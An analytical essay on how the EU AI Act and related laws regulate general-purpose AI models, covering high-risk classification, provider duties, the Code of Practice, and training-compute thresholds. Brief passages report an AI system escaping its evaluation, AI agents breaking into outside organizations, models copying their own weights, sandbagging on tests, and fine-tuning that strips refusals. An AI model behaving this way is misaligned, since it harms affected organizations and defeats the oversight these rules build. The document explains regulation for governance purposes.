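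Rules about technology also encourage evasion. The paper's example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for inserting or changing particular genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which gave them commercially useful traits without the regulated technique. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. A law based on a crop's effects would have been harder to avoid.

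Finally, the legal fields that general-purpose AI affects already have their own doctrines and experts, and a single AI law could sideline those experts. Copyright lawyers, for example, know how to distinguish infringement from fair use, and biosecurity officials know how to control dangerous materials.

The case is persuasive for discrimination in hiring. The most important facts are the job, the applicants and the weight that managers give to the ranking, and the employer is best placed to know them. The approach is less convincing as a complete system of enforcement. Regulators would have to supervise every employer, school and lender that uses the models, rather than the few companies that develop them, and each user would have to discover the same defects separately. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should still share responsibility for harm further down the chain, because they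 keep control of the core of their systems and have great market power.

### The hiring assistant under each approach

The employer in Case A is unlikely to avoid the high-risk label by arguing that the assistant only makes a first selection and a manager decides. DLA Piper explains that under the draft guidelines, the key question is whether a tool materially influences the decision. Tools that filter, score or rank candidates usually do, and an employer cannot avoid the label by dividing the work among several tools. Software that only structures the data in CVs or finds duplicates may not count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) adds that the exemption for minor tasks is not available for systems that profile people, as recruitment systems usually do.

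The use is therefore high-risk, but who owes the provider's duties depends on the legal approach and on what the assistant's provider has written.

| Situation | Employer | Company that sells the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The terms exclude hiring, but the marketing promotes it (draft guidelines, paragraph 12) | Deployer, with lighter duties | Provider of a high-risk system: must manage risks, check data, document and test the system, and allow for human oversight |
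| The terms and all other materials exclude hiring (Article 25) | Becomes the provider and owes all of those duties | Owes no high-risk duties and no help |
| Nothing excludes hiring, and a court rejects the Commission's presumption (Article 25) | Becomes the provider and owes all of those duties | Must supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing |
| The law regulates uses only | Answers for its hiring under employment and discrimination law | Owes no duties merely for having built a general model |

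The first row assumes that an assistant counts as high-risk under paragraph 12 even if its provider wrongly failed to classify it as high-risk. Otherwise the employer might also become a provider.

The second row is the least satisfactory. It is fair to hold the employer responsible because it ignored a clear warning, but it has no right to the information it would need to do the job properly. CEE Legal Matters describes how the breach might come to light when a rejected applicant asks for her data under EU data protection law and learns that an assistant screened her CV without the required checks.

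A better division would give each company the tests it can run. The assistant's original provider can check once, for all its customers, whether the system ranks otherwise identical CVs differently when the name suggests another sex or ethnic origin. The employer can check whether the rankings make sense for its own vacancies and whether its managers rely on them too much. The law could keep purpose as a trigger under this division, but the original provider's duty to help would have to apply even if its terms forbid using the assistant for hiring, at least once the provider knows that customers ignore those terms.

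### Dangers that no downstream company can fix

Purpose-based rules work less well when the danger lies in what the model can do. Suppose a model can guide a novice through the production of a pathogen. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on it can block questions about biology in its own product, but the same model remains available to everyone else. Usually only the developer can retrain the model or restrict access to it, at least until it publishes the weights. The refusals that Dantas mentions are an example of the developer's control, because the developer trained them into the model before any customer had chosen a use.

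A loss of control may involve no downstream company. The AI system that escaped from its evaluation in 2026 had no deployer who could have changed its purpose, and no sector regulator was responsible for it.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if rules about uses are impractical for the risk, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits of the rules outweigh their costs. They compare the worst risks of general-purpose AI with those of nuclear power, where governments regulate materials and facilities directly because punishing someone after a meltdown would be too late. Their examples of catastrophic harm are AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control over advanced AI.

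They also have a partial answer on biological weapons that does not require regulating the model. An attacker needs an idea, the genetic data for a pathogen, a live sample, and the means to grow, test and spread it. Governments can intervene at several of these points, for example by screening orders for biological materials or licensing the researchers who handle dangerous ones. Information from a model does not remove the need for a laboratory. Wang and colleagues concede, however, that AI could weaken these barriers by merging several steps into one, speeding up the work, or finding a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls.

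This answer does not work well for cyberattacks or loss of control. A system that breaks into computers needs network access and computing power, which its developer has already given it for ordinary work, and there is no equivalent of a pathogen sample for a supplier to withhold. For these dangers, the law needs a trigger that applies to the model or its developer before anyone has chosen a use.

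## The general-purpose model as the regulated thing: what the EU requires of providers

Chapter V of the AI Act sets out the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply before anyone has chosen a use. They took effect on 2 August 2025. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model owes duties for the model under this chapter, and may owe others for the chatbot as a system. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that model providers have these duties because one model can end up in many different products, whose makers need to understand what it can do.

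### From a definition to a number

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities. The model must display "significant generality", handle many distinct tasks and fit into many products. Most such models learn by self-supervision, predicting parts of their training data without human labels, but the definition doesn't require this. The definition applies whether the provider offers the model as a download or through an app. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

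The definition of a general-purpose model does not depend on its intended purpose, so a provider cannot escape it by rewording its terms of use. An AGI on the EU market would plainly qualify, and no official would first have to decide whether it was an AGI. The drawback is that the definition also covers many ordinary models.

A company cannot measure "significant generality", so the Commission added a number in its July 2025 guidelines. It considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Language counts, whether written or spoken, because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

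The Commission derived the figure from recital 98 of the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the weights inside the model) and a large amount of training data. For many large language models, a simple formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The Commission's examples show that the formula and the recital can give different results. A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to about 1.3×10^23 operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5×10^22, which is below it, although the model has more than six times as many parameters.

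The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, so a provider could ask the EU's Court of Justice to disregard the threshold. In practice, the threshold probably settles most cases, because compute is far easier to check than generality.

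A company can be a model's provider even if it offers the model in the EU for free or from another continent. A website that only hosts the file is not the provider. A developer that supplies its model outside the EU can clearly rule out its distribution and use on the EU market, much as the company's terms in Case A forbid use for hiring. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider, so the customer would have to document training that someone else did.

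### What every provider owes

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
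- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect works whose owners have reserved their rights
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The duty to inform other companies fills part of the gap that Boine and Rolnick found in the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a software firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is entitled to learn what tasks the model is meant for and how to integrate it. The firm is also entitled to learn what kind of data the model was trained on, where the data came from and how the developer selected it. It doesn't receive the data itself, so it cannot check directly whether the data represents local job applicants. The employer in Case A probably gains nothing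 from this duty, because it uses a finished assistant and does not build the model into a system of its own.

Article 53 supports Wang and colleagues' complaint that rules for models without a shared purpose are shallow. A provider whose model ranks applicants unfairly can still comply fully if its paperwork is complete. But the paperwork does not depend on a shared purpose. It covers what the model was trained on and how it performed in testing, facts that are the same whether the customer is a hospital or a bank and that often only the developer knows. The rules for hospitals and banks can then govern how they use the model. The objection is more serious when a law requires the developer to prevent harm, which the EU does only for models with systemic risk.

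### The extra duties for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provider of such a model four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

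A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this category, but it cannot rely on safeguards to do so. In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects that argument because the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it. Under the high-risk rules, by contrast, a provider's documents can be enough to avoid classification if they consistently exclude high-risk uses.

Article 55 is brief and does not specify how good an evaluation has to be or how much risk is too much. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

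Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments and may reduce a fine because of them. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions.

### Risk tiers and forecasts

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a safety framework, much like the one California requires of large developers. A signatory identifies the risks from a model, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the whole process at least once before release, and run lighter tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount.

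The decision depends on risk tiers, levels of danger that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. For biological weapons, a company might put a model in tier 1 if it only repeats textbook information, in tier 2 if it helps a trained biologist fix a failed experiment, and in tier 3 if it can guide a novice through the whole process. The framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require.

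A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. This is the most demanding commitment in the chapter. Because it applies during development, a company that cannot make the risks of a half-trained model acceptable is supposed to stop training it.

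The company must also forecast when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now, justify the forecast, and state its assumptions. In the example, a company whose best model is in tier 2 might estimate a 20 percent chance of reaching tier 3 within six months and a 60 percent chance within a year. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it, so it can learn of a danger before the model exists. But the chapter sets no penalty for a wrong forecast, and a company may be reluctant to tell a regulator that its next model will be dangerous.

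The tiers also help to answer Wang and colleagues. Signatories must always assess four risks. For three of them, weapons, loss of control and cyberattack, a developer can learn a good deal by testing the model, whatever product it later becomes part of. Other risks on the chapter's longer list, such as discrimination and harm to public mental health, depend much more on how the model is used, and a company has to analyse them only if it finds that they are systemic for its model. The chapter is therefore strictest about the risks for which the lack of a shared purpose matters least. The fourth risk, manipulation, is a doubtful case because its effect also depends on a product's reach.

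### Reports and outside evaluation

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The company must submit the report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The company can release the model without waiting for the Office's approval.

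The company must update the report if the model changes materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. This requirement covers Case C, where a model gains much of its ability after its original training. The company generally sends an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. They should have expertise in the risk concerned, enough time (at least 20 business days in most cases) and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access matters because a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them without its safeguards. The evaluators must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

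The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al., 2025) allows two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluation. One applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its scores on the relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. A model released before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This provision offers little to companies at the frontier, whose new models will usually score higher than anything from early 2025.

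The other exception is for companies that search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find no qualified evaluator. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that the field of outside evaluators is still developing, so a search may fail because no qualified evaluator is available. It may also fail because the company offers poor terms, and an official could find it hard to tell which was the cause.

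### Incident deadlines and security

The chapter turns the Act's "without undue delay" into fixed periods, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or their copying by the model itself | 5 days |
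| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report harm if it reasonably suspects that its model caused it. It must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's law allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, so if an AI agent broke into another company's systems, the company would have to report it in Europe well before it had to in California. Near misses have no separate deadline, but one can require the company to revise its report on the model.

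Samwald and colleagues require a company to plan its security against, at least, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company must also plan for insiders, including its own AI models. The chapter does not name hostile states, though a company has to consider any other attackers it expects. These commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, since stealing it would gain an attacker little. They also end once the company publishes the model's weights.

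### Case E: the modified open model

Suppose the open model in Case E, before another company modifies it, has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.25×10^13) = 3×10^25 operations.

At that size, the open licence does not reduce the original developer's duties. Article 53 exempts open models from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform other companies, and Article 54 exempts them from the duty to appoint a representative. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk, so the developer in Case E must meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55. Even the developer of a smaller open model must have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data.

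To qualify, a smaller model must also have an open licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. It also excludes models that people can reach only through the developer's own website if the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. It accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

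The company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the original training compute, so for a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. To exceed it by training the whole model further, the company would need about 4.2 trillion new tokens, a third of the original amount. Its version would then count as a model with systemic risk. The company would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, but its documentation under Article 53 would need to cover only the modification.

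If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead one third of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or about 3.3×10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10^23 FLOP. A company can count the parameters of an open model, but it may not know how many tokens the developer trained it on.

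| Original training compute | Compute used for the modification | Line | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25, known | 2.4×10^20 (100 million tokens) | 10^25 | No |
| 3×10^25, known | 5×10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| 3×10^25, unknown to the modifier | 5×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 3×10^25, known | 1.2×10^25 | 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
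| 9×10^24, known | 2.5×10^24 | 3×10^24 | No, although the total is 1.15×10^25 |

Some of these results are odd. A modification using 5×10^24 operations may or may not make the modifier a provider, depending on whether the original developer disclosed its training compute. In the last row, the final model took more than 10^25 operations to train, yet on a literal reading neither company owes the duties in Article 55, because the original developer stayed below the threshold for the presumption and the modifier stayed below the one-third threshold. The duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model. Several companies could also modify a model one after another, each staying just below the one-third threshold.

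The first row shows the more serious problem. Training on a hundred million tokens could be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and would take about one forty-thousandth of the compute at which the modifier becomes a provider. The rule measures how much training somebody added, which is a poor guide to whether the change was harmful. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". In its FAQ, it presents the high threshold as a benefit because most developers can adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

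The Code partly addresses this by requiring a signatory's safeguards to be robust enough for the way it releases the model, including against attacks that remove them by fine-tuning. The original developer should therefore expect modifications that take little compute and ask, before it publishes the weights, whether the model would still be safe without its refusals. It seems right to place this duty on the developer before release, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The Commission could also argue that the one-third threshold is only indicative, and that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk however little compute it takes. But the FAQ describes the one-third rule as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a small company that relied on it would have a reasonable defence.

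### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. *Article 101* (European Commission edition) also lets it fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 30 percent of turnover, for a start-up with €50 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for giving misleading answers, or for refusing access for an evaluation. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

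The staff is small for these powers. Shortly before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for reports from companies that build on other companies' models.

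By October, attention had turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organizations during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, so it sent both of them questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

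*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. For models still being tested, the companies could point to Article 3(63), which excludes models used only for research and development before release. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. In its guidelines, it also counts a model's life from the start of the main training run and treats cyberattacks related to a model as serious incidents.

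Uuk reports that the Commission sent follow-up questions in November, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are sensible, but they show that the regulator still had much to learn from the companies three months after it gained its powers.

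### How much depends on the provider's word

The same month, three AI policy organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent the European Council an open letter whose supporters included the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

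A provider estimates its own training compute, and the guidelines accept a margin of error of 30 percent. A provider that honestly reports 8×10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04×10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Under the Code, the provider also defines its own risk tiers, decides whether a model resembles a safe one, selects the outside evaluators and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

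Some reliance on what providers report is unavoidable, since nobody else has the training records when a model is new. Tax authorities also start with what people declare, and use audits and penalties to keep them honest. The AI Office can legally do the same. It can demand the records, test the model and fine a company for a false answer, and employees can report false answers through the whistleblower channel. With 36 people in its evaluation unit, the Office is more likely to lack the staff for enough audits than the power to carry them out.

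Self-declaration is also less of a problem here than in the high-risk rules, where a provider can escape a duty by leaving hiring out of its stated purpose, without saying anything false. A general-purpose model provider's duties depend on the compute it actually used for training, so understating that figure is a false statement and doesn't change the duties.

The risk tiers are closer to intended purpose than the compute threshold is, because each company defines its own tiers. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a company to justify its tiers but does not prescribe common ones, so one company could release a model that another would hold back as too dangerous. An official can check a compute figure against the company's records, but has no similar way to show that a tier is too lenient. The Code is meant to apply only until the EU has harmonised technical standards, which could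 set the same tiers for every company.

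## Training compute as a trigger: how it is counted and why lawmakers chose it

The AI Act's extra duties for systemic risk and California's duties for frontier models both depend on training compute, which a developer can estimate from the model's size and the amount of training text.

### Counting the operations

In the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, the six comes from the way training works. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

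6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 operations.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts at 3.8×10^25. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

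Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models P is the number used per token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs 4.5×10^24 operations to train on the same text. Counting all the parameters would give 9×10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

Another method starts from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an average of 40 percent of full speed, 20,000 of these chips would need about 24 weeks to train the model in the example.

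### What "cumulative" compute includes

Article 51 of the EU AI Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Under Recital 111, this covers the computation for everything a developer does to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long main run on general data), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model).

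Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14 percent. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would mean recalculating the total for every version.

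Even a small addition can push a model over the threshold. If pre-training took 9×10^24 operations and fine-tuning added 14 percent, the total would be 1.03×10^25, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The percentages also date from 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The EU's broader count therefore seems the better choice now, though it is harder to apply.

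In Case B, a developer trains a small model on synthetic data from a larger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens for the small model. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8×10^23 operations, which count toward the small model's total under recital 111. The recital's examples do not include the 3.6×10^25 operations used to train the larger model.

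The American texts count "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. Nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic today, but Heim and Koessler advise the EU to say simply "operations", in case that changes.

### The thresholds in law

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, trace the first compute threshold in force to the US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

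The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second combined with very fast networking. At full speed, such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's legislature used the same number in Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in 2024. The final bill also required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million. It covered modified versions of such models if the modification took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. As Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts, he asked whether the law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".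 A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to parliament. The decree sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations.

| Law, bill or guidance | Threshold | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
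|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Duty to report plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Defined "controlled models", which faced extra requirements | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | In force |
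| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Not binding |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model | Bill |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Condition for duties to assess and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents | In force |

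### A presumption or a definition

The EU's AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it can try to show that the presumption is wrong in its case.

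A company that spends 1.2×10^25 operations on a badly designed model could argue that the model is far from the most advanced if it does no better on tests than models a tenth of its size. The presumption therefore determines who has to produce the evidence. The provider must rebut it if a model is above the threshold, while the Commission must make the case for designating a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

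Under California's definition, a model that took 1.1×10^26 operations to train is a frontier model and one that took 9×10^25 is not, regardless of how well either performs. A developer can dispute the operation count but can't rebut the classification that follows from it.

A definition gives companies certainty and is easy for the state to apply, since no official has to judge how capable a model is. A presumption lets the regulator correct mistakes in both directions, but somebody has to examine each rebuttal, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. The extra work is worthwhile in the EU because the duties there are heavier. A crude definition does little harm to a developer that only has to publish a short report, but a developer that has to carry out a full assessment of systemic risk for a harmless model has good reason to object.

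The French developer Mistral AI appears to fall in the tenfold gap between the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1×10^25 operations to train Mistral Large 2, which is above the EU line. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's line of 10^26 to decide which countries have a frontier developer, and counts none in France because Mistral's models fall below it.

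### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. The most important of their six reasons is that compute correlates with risk, which they acknowledge is also the most controversial.

Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if somebody misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals, and people use them more widely and rely on them more. Each of these links holds only roughly, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

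Epoch AI's work partly tests the link between compute and capability. When developers publish too little about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly good for a quantity that varies over many orders of magnitude. However, Epoch AI fitted the method only to models that use compute about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family or better, and does not apply it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The link is therefore strongest among models built in similar ways at about the same time.

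Measuring compute also costs little, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars, so the company has to plan the run in detail and will have estimated the compute for its own purposes. A regulator can therefore require strong protection against theft of the weights before they exist. By contrast, a test of dangerous abilities needs at least a partly trained model, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

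Another advantage is that developers cannot easily manipulate the figure. A developer might train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute alone produces a weaker model. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters less to a regulator, because the model falls below the threshold either way.

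Heim and Koessler also value compute because outsiders can verify it, at least in principle, without seeing the developer's code or data. A cloud company, for example, knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. At that rate, the 400-billion-parameter example would cost about $25 million. These figures assume cheap chip rental and leave out salaries and failed experiments. The number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so by late 2026 a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 might cost little more than $3 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, so a threshold of 10^26 protects small firms much better.

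### A first filter

Because compute is a rough guide, Heim and Koessler would use it only as an "initial filter". A regulator would ask for information about every model above the threshold and require its developer to test it. The test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would also let the regulator require a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights, provided that the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

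The underlying principle is that a rough measure should trigger only light duties, with costly or restrictive ones reserved for measures closer to the risk itself. Other areas of law already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies the danger of a contaminant in detail only if its concentration passes a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, even though a large platform can be harmless.

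California's law mostly fits this principle, since compute alone triggers only its lighter duties. The AI Act goes further, because a company whose model passes 10^25 must reduce risks as well as assess them. Heim and Koessler think compute can still serve as a filter under the Act if the Code of Practice makes safeguards depend on evaluation results. The final Code does this through risk tiers, although each company defines its own.

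Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, defended compute thresholds in 2024 by arguing that a law based only on tests of dangerous abilities would require every developer to run expensive evaluations. Those developers would include thousands of start-ups whose models could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon. This is a good reply to Newsom's objection, because a law that evaluates actual risks, as he wanted, still needs a quick way to decide which models to evaluate. The reply assumes that the dangerous models are above the threshold, which is an empirical question.

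Supporters of compute thresholds would not apply them to every AI risk. A hiring tool of any size can discriminate, and a small model can infringe copyright. Heim and Koessler would deal with discrimination mainly through rules on how AI is used, and with copyright through requirements for all general-purpose models.

### How many models the thresholds catch

Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 contains 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more. Only two estimates are above 10^26, those for xAI's Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10^26), and Epoch AI labels the second speculative. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models are also above 10^25.

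Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates. They assigned 40 percent of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of training compute. They then drew models at random from each size group until they had used up the group's share.

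| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The AI Act would not apply to all of these models, since developers release some only in China, for example. But if all 165 were on the EU market, the AI Office's evaluation unit would have between four and five models per person, based on its August 2026 staff of 36.

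If growth is steady, Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Nobody has published a full count for late 2026, but the available evidence suggests a number near the lower end of this range.

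Epoch AI still lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 operations, barely more than Grok-3's. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok-3, in line with the longer trend, it would now be around 8×10^27.

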